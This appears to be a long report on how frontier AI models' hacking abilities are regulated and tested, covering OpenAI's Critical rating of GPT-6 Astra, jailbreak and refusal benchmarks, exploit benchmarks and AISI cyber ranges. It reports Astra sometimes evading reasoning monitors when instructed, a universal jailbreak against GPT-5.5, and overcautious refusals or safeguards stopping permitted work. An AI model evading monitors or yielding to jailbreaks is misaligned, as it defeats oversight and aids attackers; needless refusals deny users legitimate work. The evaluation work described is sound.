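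New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was divided like SB 53, with one part covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other covering a model that, without meaningful human intervention, committed what would be a crime. Future of Privacy Forum noted that the bill was also narrower on liability, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, so it probably has the same gap for human attackers who use a model as a tool.

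### Britain

Britain has no statute that defines the cyber risk from advanced models or requires developers to test for it. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply a hacking tool intending someone to use it in a computer crime, but a company that sells a general programming model would not normally have that intention.

Testing in Britain depends on the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model. Companies give it access by agreement, often before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's consent, as it did for its July 2026 comparison of Chinese models.

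The institute is more independent of developers than an evaluator they hire, since it has its own budget and designs its own tests. But it can see unreleased models only if developers agree, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. If a test goes badly, the institute can warn the developer and inform ministers, but it cannot delay the release. The European Commission has the legal powers that the institute lacks, but has had less time to build up expertise in testing.

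### Why lawmakers rely on company policies

The European Code and SB 53 both require companies to write frameworks with thresholds, but neither sets the thresholds for cyber attacks. Many of these frameworks already existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had promised to set and publish thresholds for severe risks, and lawmakers then built on that promise.

One reason is that tests go out of date quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI used a set of capture-the-flag tasks and a public benchmark, CVE-Bench, to judge whether a model had reached the company's High level. By September it had retired both because its models had become too good at them. A law that named those tests would have been out of date within seven months, and a legislature would probably not have replaced them in time.

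The companies also have the unreleased models, the computing power to test them and many of the people who know how. A regulator without that expertise might set a threshold so low that it blocked ordinary programming tools, or so high that it never applied. These are good reasons to let developers propose thresholds, but weaker reasons to let them decide alone whether a model has crossed one, because an outside body with enough staff could do that.

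### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described the hacking abilities that would worry them, but in different forms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one "critical capability level" for cyber attacks. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for other dangers but listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate.

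| Developer and level | Ability that would reach it | What the developer undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Strong safeguards before release and tighter security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards strong enough for this level |
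| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a review of the safety case before general release |
| Anthropic, no formal level | Ability under investigation: greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Expert assessment and possible limits on access |

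OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, so testers can look for those abilities directly. Google's level describes added harm, which is closer to what matters but harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Anthropic has no formal threshold, which avoids setting one that might be wrong but leaves outsiders with no fixed promise to check. It still limits who can use its most capable hacking models.

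The developers also set a much higher threshold for severe harm than California does. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, would fall far short. OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms, but its framework concentrates on disasters that no cyberattack has yet caused. A model could make attacks like NotPetya more common before it posed the risks that OpenAI wrote the framework to address.

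### How GPT-5.3-Codex became High

In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 per cent on the same exercise in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required attackers to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It assigned each of these three skills a test and a warning threshold.

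GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and only slightly better on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications (90 per cent, up from 87). It improved most on OpenAI's own cyber range, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight.

OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached High, though it did not claim that these results proved it had. It described success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient, because the simulated networks had few of the distractions of a real one and no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond.

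Outside testing gave little evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was much more capable than earlier models. Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3, found that it succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks and 72 per cent of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100 and 80 per cent. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High was therefore somewhat more cautious than Irregular's findings supported, which suggests that the company does not always interpret its tests in the way most convenient to it.

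Despite the High rating, anyone with an account could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to create malware, steal passwords or chain exploits together against other people's systems. Automated monitors checked prompts and answers, and OpenAI could send risky requests to a weaker model. People who often used the riskier functions had to prove their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* also invited security teams that needed more permissive models to apply for a separate programme. The next month, OpenAI extended protections for the High level to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

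### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August, six months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the day before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent. It also promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

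In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. The April 2025 text does not specify them. In August 2026 the company slowed development but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the latest models the company planned to release. The pause was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Smaller training runs then continued under new controls, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

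Under the new controls, OpenAI isolated the computers that ran code written by the model and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Whether OpenAI complied with the rule to halt depends on whether these controls counted as the missing Critical standard. That was for OpenAI to decide, so the strictest promise in its framework is hard for an outsider to enforce.

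On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) cites benchmarks, as well as trials that OpenAI's own experts supervised. The trials bear most directly on the threshold because they tested Astra on well-defended, widely used software. The experts could step in for safety reasons and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the search. Astra had the source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents.

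According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it found unknown flaws in an operating system and within 12 hours built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

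This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, since Astra attacked real products and used flaws that nobody had reported. But the trials still don't show everything in the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and exploits "of all severity levels". Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench tasks. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

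Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or different meanings of "hardened". OpenAI withheld the product names because users might not yet have installed fixes. Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence whether Astra clearly meets the definition or comes close to it. Treating it as Critical was the safer choice either way.

### The conditions of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The framework allows a release at that level when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did.

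OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters and account checks to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

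OpenAI worried about the model's own behaviour as well as its users', so it also monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning for signs that the model is doing something unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop harmless work, even work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the programming interface stops.

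OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. This may not matter much in ordinary use, because Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It would matter if an attacker found a way to give the model similar instructions.

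In November 2026 OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rated Critical. OpenAI's framework had linked that rating with a halt in development, but within three months the company was selling a Critical-rated model, at first only to selected customers approved for advanced security work. It planned to extend access to all approved customers within weeks. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown.

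### Developers who grade themselves

The main criticism of these arrangements is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and earns money from the release. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The argument is that one company's restraint achieves little once the same ability is available elsewhere. This has some merit, especially if open-weight models follow closed ones within months.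 But if several companies reasoned this way, each could loosen its rules in response to the others.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The reviewers graded written policies, so a company would get no credit for doing more than its policy promised. The low scores still matter because the European Code and SB 53 both depend on these frameworks, and a company can easily comply with a vague one.

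OpenAI responds that it does not rely on its own staff alone. It consults outside experts, pays attention to tests by companies such as Irregular and publishes some unflattering results, including the one about evading monitors. In its August post it also promised to revise the framework and involve external organisations. The two classifications partly support its case, since OpenAI put a model in the High class without firm proof and delayed parts of Astra's development at what it called great cost. But a Critical rating also advertises a model's power to security customers, so a severe rating is not always against the company's interests.

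The Commission's new powers could provide a more independent check, at least for models on the European market. But to reproduce OpenAI's browser result, officials would need a version of Astra without its usual restrictions, experts who can recognise a genuine zero-day, and enough computing power to run up to 64 agents for 41 hours.

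## Tests of separate skills: malicious code, flaws and exploits

Most tests are far cheaper than OpenAI's trial attack on a browser. They cover one skill at a time and use software to mark the results, so a developer can give every new model hundreds of tasks. The simplest are safeguard tests, in which testers ask a model for malicious code and count how often it refuses.

### Requests for malicious code

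Meta built one of the first large tests of this kind, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). Its researchers joined sentence fragments into requests for help with cyberattacks and used a language model to vary the wording. One request was for a script that searches a network for services an intruder could take over. A second model judged whether the tested model's text reply would help an attacker. The tested models complied with 53 per cent of the requests on average, and those specialised in programming complied more often than the others.

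The judge was right about 94 per cent of the replies it marked as helpful to an attacker, but it missed 16 per cent of the helpful replies. If those rates held for the whole test, the true compliance rate was about 59 per cent (0.53 × 0.94 ÷ 0.84). *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) added legitimate requests that sound suspicious, to measure how often a model wrongly refuses them.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public sets of harmful coding requests, released between 2023 and 2025. They warn against comparing refusal rates from different sets. The results they collected support this, because refusal rates changed with how the requests were presented. In a 2024 test of 11 models on a set called RMCBench, the models refused 40 per cent of requests made in words alone, but only 12 per cent of those that came with existing code to work on. In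 2025, 29 models refused 61 per cent of the malware requests in MalwareBench, and 40 per cent after researchers rewrote the requests with 11 known jailbreak methods. In a third set, MOCHA, spreading a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages lowered one model's refusal rate by 54 percentage points.

Test results also depend on whether testers ask for a program or an explanation. In an unpublished comparison of 13 programming models, Young and Moody found that the models nearly always refused to explain harmful techniques but were more willing to write programs that used them. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A Chinese provider that filled its question bank with questions about malware, instead of requests to write it, could make such a model look much safer than it is.

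Developers now generate many of the test requests automatically. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on cybersecurity, biology and violence. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra could not pass just by recognising a familiar style. But the attacker models had aimed the prompts at earlier OpenAI models, so those models were likely to do badly. If the refusal rates given earlier, 91.5 per cent for Astra and 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, come from this set, the gap probably exaggerates Astra's advantage against new attacks.

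OpenAI's second test is stricter. An attacker model talks to Astra over several turns and changes its approach after each answer. Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a fixed number of attempts. A model that gave no harmful help in 91.5 per cent of attempts would pass a test of ten independent attempts only about 41 per cent of the time (0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model with a high average can still fail against a persistent attacker. OpenAI runs both tests without the filters used in the finished product, so they measure only one layer of the product's protection.

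People can also find weaknesses that a fixed set of tests misses. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration fault.

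### Whether the code would work

Counting refusals doesn't distinguish working malicious code from broken code, so the MalwareBench researchers also had a judge model rate each reply from 1 (irrelevant text) to 4 (complete malicious code). *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that most models produced code rated 4 for more than half of the requests.

Those ratings are only roughly reliable. When three specialists rated 300 replies, the best judge model matched their ratings about 80 per cent of the time, and two others did so less than 70 per cent of the time. The best judge's agreement rose to about 90 per cent when it only had to separate the upper two levels from the lower two. Young and Moody also found that none of the 13 sets came with a standard measure of how far raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. Raters could easily disagree about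 a reply that opens with a warning and then supplies half a program.

Running the code removes some of this doubt. JAWS-Bench, an October 2025 test set for programming agents, uses software to check whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, and whether the code is syntactically valid and runs. Agents built on seven models accepted 61 per cent of the requests made in words, but only 27 per cent of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish. Measuring compliance alone would have made the danger look more than twice as great. The agents did better when the malware was already mostly written. When they had to supply a missing function in a project with several files, about 75 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and 32 per cent of the outputs were ready to use.

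A program can also run without doing what its author wanted. *MalTool* (2026) describes a separate checker for each of 13 malicious behaviours. The researchers generated 100 programs for each behaviour, ran them in a controlled environment and looked for the expected effect. They also rejected programs too similar to ones they had already accepted. The programs are disguised as tools for AI agents, so an AI system that can write them may not be able to write malware for ordinary computers.

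RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, includes a test in which models complete 160 unfinished functions to produce eight kinds of malware. RedCode scored the results with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. This method is convenient, but it can count the most dangerous results as failures, because original malware may escape every scanner.

### Capture-the-flag suites

Capture-the-flag tasks don't need a judge, because a program can check whether the model submitted the right string. The model receives a target, such as a website, a compiled program or an encrypted message, and tools for working on it. A pass shows that the model can solve a puzzle designed to be solvable, but not that it could choose a target or remain unnoticed in a real network. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic sorted these tasks into websites, cryptography, exploitation of programs, networks and reverse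 engineering (working out what a compiled program does).

The older suites have become too easy. Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions, and Anthropic uses 35 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 per cent of those in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved them all in the first half of 2026, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's Mythos Preview report. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models.

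Models are starting to solve most of the tasks in newer suites too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 puzzles in the Atomic suite at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Counting a task as solved after a single success, as PACEbench does with its five attempts, makes a model look more dependable than it is. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent.

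### The British suite of 95 tasks

AISI's suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The advanced tasks, which AISI developed with the security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, include reverse engineering, exploiting several kinds of memory flaw, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. Unpacking is mainly defensive work, but someone who can do it may also learn how to disguise malware.

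The Decoder reports average success rates from spring 2026 on the highest level, called Expert:

| Model | Expert tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so the results don't establish which was better. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is more informative. GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent at the Practitioner level. Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. No Expert score for GPT-6 Astra appears to be public.

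According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. A model might save a skilled attacker that much time on one step, but it would not necessarily shorten a whole operation by the same proportion, since other steps may take longer or fail.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI also uses its short tasks to track how quickly models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the measure, called a cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI mainly uses a rate of 80 per cent.

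The calculation starts with how long each task takes an expert. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then gives each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task and works out how the model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete four out of five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself might take more or less time.

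Suppose, for illustration, that a model's odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles:

| Expert time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This imaginary model has a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and 64 minutes at 50 per cent, so a horizon figure is incomplete without its success rate.

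In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

The later estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also compared it with data from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how well models do longer software tasks, and those data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, so the similar result supports the estimate but doesn't confirm the exact figure.

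Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say how much better, because it can measure a model's horizon only if the model starts to fail as tasks get longer. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would get almost the same results as one with a true horizon of 200.

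AISI can still calculate horizons for such models only because it limits the number of tokens they can use. Without the limit, the models succeed too often. The limit also keeps results comparable over time, but it is low. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

The time an expert needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the Expert level. AISI may have used different token limits for the two results, but they still suggest that the tasks that take people longest are not always the hardest for models. This is a reason to distrust very precise doubling times, although the direction of change is much clearer than the rate.

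### Triggering known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, whereas puzzle designers usually create the flaws themselves. All the vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs with huge numbers of random inputs. The AI agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code before the fix. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program, see what happens and try again.

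The testers run this input on two versions of the program. The input must crash the old version but not the repaired one. The second run excludes inputs that trigger some other flaw. Both versions contain added checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program when it misuses memory.

CyberGym has four levels of help:

- Level 0: the agent gets the code but no description, and has to look for flaws itself.
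- Level 1: it also gets the description. This is the standard test.
- Level 2: it also gets a record of where a known crash occurred.
- Level 3: it also gets the repair.

The last level resembles what exploit_agent did with security updates, and level 0 is closest to the search for a zero-day.

In the 2025 paper, the best result was 22.0 per cent, from GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Mythos Preview reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cautions that Anthropic ran it on all 1,507 tasks, while the 2025 results came from a sample of 300. This difference makes the comparison rough but is unlikely to explain a rise of 60 points. By June, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, had reached 85.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8 per cent, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Anthropic still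 used CyberGym for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 but left it out of the cyber tests it reported for Claude Opus 5 a month later.

A high score shows that a model can read a large program and work out how to reach a particular weak point. This is hard even for experts, who take about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, according to a finding that Wang and colleagues cite. But making a program crash does not show that a model can break into a system. CyberGym also covers only memory flaws, mostly in C and C++ programs. It does not test the use of stolen passwords or badly configured servers, which attackers often exploit.

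Wang and colleagues' agents also found 34 zero-days, some by accident during the benchmark and others in a separate search of 431 projects. These discoveries are better evidence than the benchmark score that the agents can find new flaws, because nobody had described the flaws to them.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the test to finding, triggering and repairing a flaw, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. CVE-Bench, which OpenAI has retired, has only 40 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. That is almost the whole difference between the scores of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex.

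### From a flaw to a working exploit

Turning a crash into control of a computer is a separate skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized commands.

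To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a secret string from a protected part of the target. Judge agents then read the record of its work and decide whether it used the assigned flaw. On 58 cases that people also checked, one judge agreed with them every time and the other 56 times.

The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences switched off, then switched them on and repeated every task a model had solved. One such defence places a program at unpredictable addresses in memory, so an attacker can't know which address to target.

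| Model | Strings retrieved | Exploits of the assigned flaw | Tasks still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped about four-fifths of the successful attempts, but Mythos Preview still built 45 exploits that got past protections used on ordinary computers.

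The official score counts only exploits of the assigned flaw, which makes models easier to compare. GPT-5.5 retrieved another 90 strings in other ways, often through a more useful flaw near the assigned one. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the total number of strings retrieved may be a better measure of danger.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor partly because it often stopped after classifying a flaw as unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, although the testers had special access without the usual filters. Some tasks may also be impossible, since the researchers don't have a known solution for each. The two-hour limit was too short for Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours.

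The researchers also used the tasks to test safeguards. With OpenAI's normal filters on and no attempt to evade them, GPT-5.5 built no exploits. In 88 per cent of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

Later ExploitGym scores are higher but not directly comparable. Machine Heart gives 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4 per cent for Astra. Machine Heart also gives about 26 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5, nearly twice the 13 per cent in the original paper, presumably because the set-up was different. It is therefore safer to compare scores from a single source.

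OpenAI also uses ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in V8. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model gets the flaw, the repair, both versions of the program and debugging tools, and has five attempts at each flaw. Astra scored 100 per cent in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5 per cent, according to Penligent. Because the testers supply the flaws, a perfect score doesn't show that Astra can break into any browser.

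OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of these old flaws, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that set, according to noze. It may have done better on the old set partly because it remembered solutions, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. During this test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit, although the score was not meant to measure that ability.

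These harder benchmarks reveal differences between models that score about the same on easier ones. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are less than two points apart on CyberGym, but Mythos Preview built 37 more exploits of assigned flaws on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that benchmarks with scores already near the maximum had hidden how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

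Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them don't always improve together either. In July 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind it at turning them into exploits. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If that explains the gap, developers may be able to limit the exploitation skills attackers need while keeping much of a model's ability to find flaws, which defenders need most.

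### How few tests involve writing malware

None of the benchmarks for flaws and exploits requires a model to write a payload that spreads, hides itself or destroys data. Anthropic reported five cyber tests for Claude Opus 5: ExploitBench, a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. None appears to test malware writing. The refusal sets include requests for malware, but most of them mainly measure whether a model is willing to write it, rather than how well it does so.

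*MalGEN* (2025) comes closer, describing a system that plans a malicious program, has a model write the parts and then assembles them so that researchers can study how the result behaves. But the researchers used only eight small open models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They left out closed models because these often restrict answers to malicious requests. Developers could solve this by giving researchers models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for ExploitGym.

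The shortage probably has practical causes. Software can instantly detect a crash or a secret string, but the quality of malware depends on its target, its purpose and how long it stays hidden. A successful test would also leave the tester with a working weapon. A well-made payload can be reused with later exploits, whereas an exploit for an old flaw loses much of its value as people update their software.

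Young and Moody found that even the refusal sets have little coverage of attacks through suppliers, on firmware (the software built into devices) or on embedded equipment. NotPetya arrived through a supplier, and Stuxnet attacked embedded equipment. NotPetya's makers also combined existing pieces into one weapon, and a model can score well on every test described here without ever doing that.

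## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

A model can pass separate tests of scanning, exploitation and password theft and still be unable to carry out a whole attack, because it must also decide for itself what to do next and apply what it learned on one machine to another. Testers measure this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent can attempt most of the steps of an attack in sequence.

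### Why testers built ranges

Britain's AISI started by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles for AI systems, and later built its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and that they poorly represented the monitoring an attacker has to avoid.

Ten experts who tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for the security company XBOW found that removing the model's access to a running system hurt its results more than removing its access to the source code, even when the flaw was only in the code. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains that many vulnerabilities come from how people configure a system or how individually secure components interact.

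Length makes an attack harder too. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has 32 steps, that every step is equally hard and that the model gets one try at each:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that solves 99 per cent of a set of puzzles looks almost the same as one that solves 95 per cent, but it would succeed nearly four times as often in this imaginary attack. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their chances are better than those in the table if they notice the failure.

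### How a range works

The designers first decide where the attack begins. AISI says its ranges start at initial network access, so the model does not have to trick an employee into letting it in. The designers also set a goal that software can check, such as retrieving a particular credential.

In most ranges, the designers arrange machines, services and vulnerabilities into a route to the goal, so that success at each stage makes the next possible. Because they know the route, they can divide it into steps and give partial credit. The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, has 32 steps grouped under nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. A model that gets stuck at step 20 has done better than one that gets stuck at step 5, although the steps are not equally hard.

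Testers then set a token budget and a number of attempts. AISI typically makes ten attempts and reports how many succeed. This count is more informative than PACEbench's rule of one success in five attempts.

As of July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could noisily scan every machine without being stopped. AISI had known about this gap since at least February 2025, when Ghanem included defensive tools in the plan for its ranges.

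### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten.

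The newer version may well be better, but ten attempts are too few to show it. If two equally good versions succeeded nine times in total, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations from end to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simulation must have been The Last Ones, because no model had yet completed AISI's other range. Digital Today dates the GPT-5.5 report to 30 April. According to The Decoder, AISI's later chart of progress on the range shows GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for security work. Success counts for "GPT-5.5" from different dates may therefore refer to different versions, so they should not be added together or read as a trend.

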